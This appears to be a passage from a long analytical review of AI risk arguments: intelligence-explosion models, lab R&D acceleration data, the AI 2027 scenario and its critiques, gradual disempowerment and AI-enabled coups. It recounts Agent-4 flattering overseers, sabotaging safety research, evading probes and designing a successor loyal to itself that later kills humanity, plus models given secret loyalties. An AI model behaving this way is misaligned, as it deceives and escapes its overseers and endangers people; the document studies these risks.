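In the derivation of r, A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power. The model therefore describes a company that can run more and more AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

But AI might become far more efficient while some of its abilities lag behind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount it produces per unit of computing power. An AI workforce that doubles every month could still be stuck on a task that none of its members can do. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord points out that performance may level off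 where no such check exists.

Modelling intelligence directly is harder because there is no agreed unit for it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale used to rate players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is essentially a logarithm of those odds. Whether AI progress counts as linear, exponential or faster can therefore depend on the scale. However, switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

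Some measures of AI performance can reach infinity without a dramatic change in the AI's abilities. An AI that stops making mistakes on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, although its accuracy has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person, has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

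### Evidence from inside the companies

OpenAI has published some of the most direct data on how much research AI can do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

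According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much this speeds up research depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks and people have to do everything AI can't. If AI does 46% of the tasks instantly, the project finishes about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times if it does 23%. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's real speed-up, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, some tasks take much longer than four hours, and agents may run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

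OpenAI also released data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers refine the model with further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

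One might expect such a break if AI was doing more of the research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, solving the problem in early 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it had not yet exploited. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". If gw is right, the fast decline will end once OpenAI has caught up, so data from the next few models should help test the explanation.

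Broader measures of capability have not shown the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the mismatch. This is only a hypothesis, but it illustrates how a model can get much better at predicting text without improving as much at research.

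METR had more access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

On one public index of AI capability, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents were still too weak to explain it. That earlier change coincided with the first reasoning models. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from reasoning training a year later. If so, the faster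 trend is weak evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development.

Another unknown is whether extra researchers can do much without extra computing power for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power and data among the possible limits on the feedback loop. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

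In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data from four AI companies to test whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In their first model, research labour and computing power were substitutes, so they could. Their second model accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, and it found that the two were complements, so more researchers would achieve little without more chips. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments give reliable lessons about large models, better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same hardware. Otherwise, researchers have to wait for enough computing power to run experiments at close to full size.

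Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. But nobody yet knows whether it will. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining growth as future work.

### Thorstad's objection to sustained growth

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, whose estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI was far below Carlsmith's, argues that the hypothesis requires implausibly fast growth for a very long time, and that its defenders have not provided strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last, and that a process with many parts slows to the pace of the part that improves least. He also points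 to physical limits on chips and energy supplies, and to chess and several other fields where steady gains in performance have required exponentially growing computing power.

Each point has a reply, although the replies vary in strength. The growth models already account for ideas getting harder to find, through the exponent β, so the answer depends on how strongly returns diminish. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of chip researchers has risen 18-fold since the 1970s, which is roughly four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times over four decades. The workforce therefore had to double only once for every five doublings of chip density, so β was about a fifth of λ. If AI software followed the same pattern and λ were 0.5, β would be 0.1 and r would be 1.4.

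This calculation overstates the case for an intelligence explosion because it credits researchers with all the progress in chips, when manufacturers also spent ever larger sums on factories and equipment. An AI company that doubled its workforce without adding computing power would be in a worse position than those manufacturers. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore stronger than his point about ideas, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress remains unresolved.

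The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks, because steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The programs are equally good on either scale, though. The risk depends on how much more capable an AI would have to become to develop a new weapon or deceive its overseers, and neither scale measures that.

Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but not that it will end soon. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth, which occurs when r is above 1, "a strong assumption". Ord lists several limits at which growth could level off, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. All of these may lie far below the limits of intelligence, or far above human ability.

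Thorstad makes a good case against confidence in growth over many orders of magnitude. His arguments are weaker against a shorter burst, such as Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress in one year. A burst of that size would not require a singularity, and r could even be below 1 if automation gave research a large enough initial boost. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

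### Why speed itself adds risk

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement could be very dangerous. The first is that it would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities might improve much faster than safety research, decision-making inside companies or society's understanding of what was happening. AI could help with safety research too, but a parliament would not pass laws ten times as fast just because AI progress had sped up tenfold.

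Faster progress would also mean larger jumps between models. If a company released a model every four months while research ran at ten times its normal speed, each release would reflect 40 months of progress at the normal rate. People would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones replaced them. That would weaken Carlsmith's reply to Soares, which relies on people heeding early, survivable failures.

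The gap between competitors would widen in the same way. A company three months behind the leader would trail by what used to be 30 months of progress. Such a lead would make it more likely that one company or AI system could dominate the rest. Ord also worries that a single misaligned AI that helps build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

Possible restrictions include limits on how much capability can increase in a month, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each AI company commit not to pass agreed limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the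 idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much better at AI research.

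## AI 2027: a dated scenario as a risk assessment

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, uses a story to explore who would control AI and what they would decide. A growth model can show how fast AI might improve, but it can't answer those questions. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the text more readable.

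The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would probably take longer than it does in the story.

### How the team built it

Through 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research enough that progress outpaces those trends. The team thought progress in that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described.

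The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it. The team also published separate forecasts of when AI would automate coding, how fast takeoff would be and what goals AI systems might have. They later recalled using their timelines and takeoff models mostly as sanity checks, so the dates in the story are judgements rather than calculated results.

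### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Takeoff in the scenario begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human coder on AI research but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that this AI would arrive in March 2027. For each later step, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power for training, then simulated how much AI would shorten that time. The speed-ups below are for progress in algorithms, relative to what humans would achieve alone.

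| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only time to next milestone | Date in race ending | Median forecast (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 years* | March 2027 | Assumed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
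| ASI | 2,000× | – | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

*With a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

A superhuman AI researcher can do all the work of the best human researcher, including choosing which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at AI research.

At the central estimates, humans alone would need 118 years to get from the first milestone to the last, and AI help cuts this to about one year. During the first step, for example, the speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times. At an intermediate speed-up of 11 times, a step that would take humans four years would take about four months.

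The fivefold speed-up is far smaller than the roughly hundredfold improvement in coding that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. The larger speed-ups are harder to justify. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* lists four improvements that a 2,500-fold speed-up might take, each of which would be a remarkable achievement on its own: choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

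Kokotajlo and Lifland's own ranges are also very wide. They thought the last step might take humans anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years, and they later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. The story needs a single date for each milestone, so someone who reads only the story won't see this uncertainty.

### One vote, two endings

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models become more dangerous as they become more useful. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, tells its overseers what they want to hear. It also reasons in a form that people cannot read directly, because this works better than English. Its successor, Agent-4, learns to succeed at tasks and to look honest, because training can check honesty only in a few areas. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and they plan to make the next model loyal to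 themselves.

OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But the probes give false alarms, and a Chinese company that has stolen an earlier model is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

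In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by giving excellent advice, then persuades the US military to let it build weapons against China, while Chinese AI systems do the same in China. The two countries' AIs later agree to build a joint successor, and people welcome the agreement as a peace deal. In 2030, when humans are in the way of its factories, the successor kills them with biological weapons and drones.

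In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating privately and brings in outside researchers. It then catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. The replacement reasons in English, which lets researchers see how its goals go wrong and train a better successor. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

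In the slowdown ending, humanity survives, but a committee of executives and officials controls the superintelligence. The committee could make its power permanent, and people outside it could then lose control of their future even though the AI is aligned. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend either ending and says the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

### What the detail shows and hides

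AI 2027 can show how events affect one another, which Carlsmith's six probabilities cannot. Stolen software shortens America's lead, and the shorter lead makes a pause seem harder to justify, so the safety team has to meet a higher standard of proof. A government could use this to look for places to intervene, for instance by strengthening security long before a crisis or deciding in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown.

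A dated scenario also contains predictions that people can check long before any catastrophe. By contrast, someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% may never learn whether that was a good estimate.

Detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. The break was easier to imagine when the invasion supplied a reason for it.

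*AI 2027* contains dozens of specific details, and each one makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 11%. This is a reason to doubt the exact sequence, but much less of a reason to doubt the danger, because many of the details are replaceable. If China didn't steal an American model, for example, another American company could supply the competitive pressure. The scenario's "race" ending, in which AI takes over, does need AI to automate research, misaligned AI to survive testing, people to keep using it despite warnings, and the AI to be capable of defeating them. An estimate of the risk should concentrate on those four conditions and include ways they could come about that the scenario doesn't describe.

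### Errors in the original timelines model

Most of the technical criticism concerned the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the forecast extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. The horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025 and doubled after 4.5 months. In the faster of this version's two main variants, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

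Those doublings add up to 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), however many there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years. The starting point therefore has little effect on when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland assumed that such a coder needs a time horizon of ten working years. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay its arrival by only about eight months, even before any speed-up from AI research. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay it by 13 years. titotal also fitted two curves that matched METR's data almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, and the other reached a time horizon of only a few months.

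The forecast had other faults. When run backwards, the model implied that AI assistance had made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated 3–30%. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. The team's preferred method was supposed to begin by extrapolating scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the code used the forecasters' own guesses for that step.

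The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejects most of titotal's objections but admits "a few outright errors". Fixing these errors and making other improvements moved the time-horizon version's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

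The team still defends faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if AI is to reach that level. It also argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. These arguments support some acceleration, but not the figure of 10% per doubling on which the dates depended.

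### The AI Futures Model and its moving dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old models with its *AI Futures Model*. It simulates the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments), and then an intelligence explosion. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

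METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, compared with eight in METR's alternative. Changing just one of the 33, which controls whether growth in time horizons accelerates, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to date the Automated Coder, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. In its simplest form, the second method is

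coding speed-up = 1 + (s − 1) × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

Here, s is today's speed-up, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time of the part of the speed-up above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold speed-up at the milestone. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

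Today's speed-up is hard to measure, though. A METR study found 1.04–1.2×, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated 4× on average. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, 1.2× gives a wait of 33 months and 4× gives 13. All three dating methods produced similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

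The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding agents had improved faster than expected, and one new model impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

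By summer 2026 the forecasts were slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident. The team also slowed takeoff somewhat in the model, because a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms.

Since summer 2026, the team's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government restrictions. The team had not made clear whether its earlier forecasts took such restrictions into account. It favors restrictions, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the team's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

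### How the predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In summer 2026 the project raised this figure to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the team dropped some of the older predictions and changed how it estimated AI's contribution to research. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

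The team says the scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 and about the gap between American and Chinese models. It predicted a gap of six months, and the actual gap was about seven. Its estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power still looks reasonable to them. They say it was wrong to predict that China would begin to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. The scenario also overestimated how prominent AI would be in opinion polls and how secure the leading companies would be by then.

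Outside evidence is also mixed. The independent comparison *AI 2027 vs. Reality* gives its verdict in its subtitle, "The Alignment Problems Arrived First". The pace score doesn't count alignment problems because it measures progress towards more capable AI. A scenario could predict capabilities too early and misbehaviour too late, and people would then be less safe than a score of 75% suggests.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which matches OpenBrain's computing spending for 2026 in the scenario. OpenAI's agents fit the scenario less well. In October 2026 they still failed at most tasks that involved writing complex code for running models, so AI would have to improve enormously in five months to outperform the best human coders by March 2027, as it does in the scenario.

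AI 2027's accuracy so far is only modest evidence for the rest of the scenario. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended trends, whereas the dangerous part depends on an unprecedented takeoff and on how a misaligned AI would behave. Kokotajlo has a good record with forecasts that extend trends. His 2021 scenario correctly predicted AI that reasons step by step, restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

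### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They treat advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own delays. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people have even more reason to adopt AI slowly.

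Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, with tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people who use ordinary software at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Agent-5 depends on that kind of political skill.

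Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not refute the first half of *AI 2027*, where the intelligence explosion happens inside one company that is eager to use its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules that out only if research itself has bottlenecks that AI can't remove, such as slow experiments or a shortage of feedback from the real world. Their argument is more effective against the second half, in which governments hand over military and economic decisions within months and factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

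Higher benchmark scores therefore do little to settle the dispute, since both views allow for them. A better test is whether faster coding speeds up research as a whole. If AI speeds up coding 20-fold but new algorithms still arrive at nearly the old rate, the bottlenecks are real, which supports the normal-technology view. Evidence for *AI 2027* would be the time between major advances shrinking from months to weeks without a matching increase in computing power.

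Revenue is another indicator. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption everywhere. Several more years of growth close to that rate would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If revenue levelled off early even as models improved, that would support it.

The last test is whether institutions still overrule an AI when its advice is usually better than their own judgment. Banks, armies and AI companies might keep the power to overrule their systems and use it regularly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in 2028, but the people in charge almost always give it.

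## Slower and human-led catastrophes: gradual disempowerment, seizure of power and war

The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on an AI deceiving its makers, but a gradual loss of human influence, a seizure of power or a war could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, the sudden takeover described in the classic literature, with an "accumulative" one. In a decisive catastrophe, the damage comes from a single superintelligent system that can reach almost every part of society. In an accumulative one, many ordinary AI systems each do limited harm, and the harms make one another worse. For example, a government might expand AI surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. Each round would weaken democratic institutions a little further.

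In this process, society loses resilience, the ability to recover from a shock. Suppose the chance of a severe shock, such as a huge cyberattack, is 5% a year. If one such shock in 1,000 would cause a permanent collapse, the risk of collapse is 0.005% a year. If years of accumulated damage raise that proportion to one in ten, the risk is 0.5% a year, or about 10% over two decades. Nearly all of that risk would come from the earlier damage, even though the cyberattack would look like the cause of the collapse.

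In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals can use networks of household devices to attack infrastructure, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of fake media have left people too distrustful to cooperate on a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

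The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that nobody could recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. The scenario better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis that Kasirzadeh also allows for, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential.

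### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a slow decline might be permanent even without a collapse. It argues that people keep economies, states and cultures serving human interests partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly, though less obviously, because these systems have always needed people to function.

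In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to fund schools and avoid provoking a revolt. Cultures depend on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

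AI could weaken all these ties. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It could also have automated police and soldiers, which would not refuse an order or join an uprising. If AI systems kept spreading a harmful ideology, it could outlast the people it harmed.

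Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, but AI might take over the new tasks as well. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

The systems could also undermine one another, as in this loop:

1. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing the same. Its profits rise, and people earn less from work.
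2. The government taxes AI profits and gives the money to the people who have lost their wages.
3. The government now depends on AI companies for revenue, and citizens depend on the government for income. They have lost leverage over the state, and the state has gained leverage over them.
4. AI companies spend part of their wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
5. Laws and attitudes become friendlier to automation, so the next company finds it easier to replace its staff.

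The second step is a sensible policy that would keep people fed, but it would make them rely on the state just when the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

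*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports part of this argument with a formal model of an AI that doesn't care about people. As the AI stops depending on people, their gains from trading with it fall to zero. Bargaining power protects them only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > share of resources people need

Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and the AI would lose the equivalent of 4% without their cooperation and another 3% in a conflict. Taking their share would then lose it 7% to gain 5%, so it does better by leaving them alone. If the AI comes to depend on people less, and would lose only 1% without their cooperation, its total loss falls to 4% and it gains by taking the 5%. Laws that still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage would protect them. But such laws are hard to sustain, because an institution that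 relies on human leverage weakens as that leverage declines.

### Would people notice in time?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only the feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people also resist by forming movements, fighting over new technologies and sometimes rejecting them. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland's work on the history of weapons, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

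Public opposition makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but some of the alternatives are violent. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before any superintelligence exists, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not be enough, because companies and countries that hold back lose out to competitors. This reply is more convincing for countries than for companies within one country, where a government can impose the same rules on all of them. Strikes, votes and consumer choices also lose influence as AI replaces people, so by the time the harm is obvious, people may have fewer ways to reverse it.

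A more detailed critique, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, first argues that if people own the companies and the computers, they receive the income AI produces even when nobody earns a wage. If AI systems could earn their own wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

But wealth has not always preserved power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights. According to the critique, only a small fraction of people would own much capital, so its argument about ownership is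 a reason to expect that some people would keep their power, but not that most would.

The critique's best point is about the dozens of people who lead the most important AI companies and governments. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders could ask them where competition was leading, and would then have little reason to keep competing until they lost power themselves. They would also have years to respond, with millions of AI researchers to help them. Gradual disempowerment seems to need AI that is aligned enough not to seize power but too poorly aligned to warn people or represent their interests, and that combination might not last.

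The critique then describes a world where it does last. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. People buy AI that flatters them and gives them an edge over their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify the choice. Those who want honest AI can still get it, but they control less of the economy each year. All this can happen without anyone seizing power, and no one has an incentive to be the first to stop.

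Handing decisions to AI might also be good, because an aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human officials. The critique warns that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A society that delegates nearly everything but can still reverse the decision would not qualify. If it cannot reverse the decision, Kulveit and colleagues would call the loss existential even if everyone lives comfortably, though someone who cares only about welfare could disagree.

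The argument that most people could gradually lose influence is much better supported than the argument that everyone could, because the second requires an explanation of why the most powerful people would let it happen.

### Using AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could deliberately seize power. Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely face coup attempts, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Coup leaders might not need human supporters if they had AI that could control robots and outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

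Forethought identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys them personally. A head of state might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, without a clear rule for illegal orders.
- AI could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to one person, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors.
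- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and nobody else would have comparable AI with which to stop them.

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. In 2030, the US government puts all advanced AI development under one project. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a secret loyalty into every new model. Outside testers can't find it because their own AI is too far behind. The armed forces buy drones and tanks that run on these models. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

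Other routes need less preparation. Someone could hack the army's robots or secretly build a private force in automated factories. An elected leader could use superhuman political advice to win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and dismantle checks on executive power. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

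Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment, but Forethought says current examples are basic and easy to discover. The danger depends on much more capable AI and on auditors falling behind the company they audit.

A coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if it gave its leaders lasting control over most of the world. Forethought thinks this is possible. A country far ahead in AI might dominate all the others, and its rulers could use AI systems to pursue their goals indefinitely, without needing human allies who might later turn on them.

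Making AI more obedient could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a fully aligned AI pursues human goals, which could give a few humans far more power than any existing technology does. If the AI were only pretending to be loyal, a coup might succeed and the AI might then remove the coup's leaders.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments divide control of military AI among several officials and buy it from several suppliers, and that independent auditors examine the models. Forethought believes these measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts early, but gives no probability with or without them. Some of the measures could conflict with other safety aims. Sharing powerful AI widely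 prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to misuse it. Keeping it in a single guarded project makes it harder to steal, but the project is easier for its director to take over.

### From a race to a war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races.

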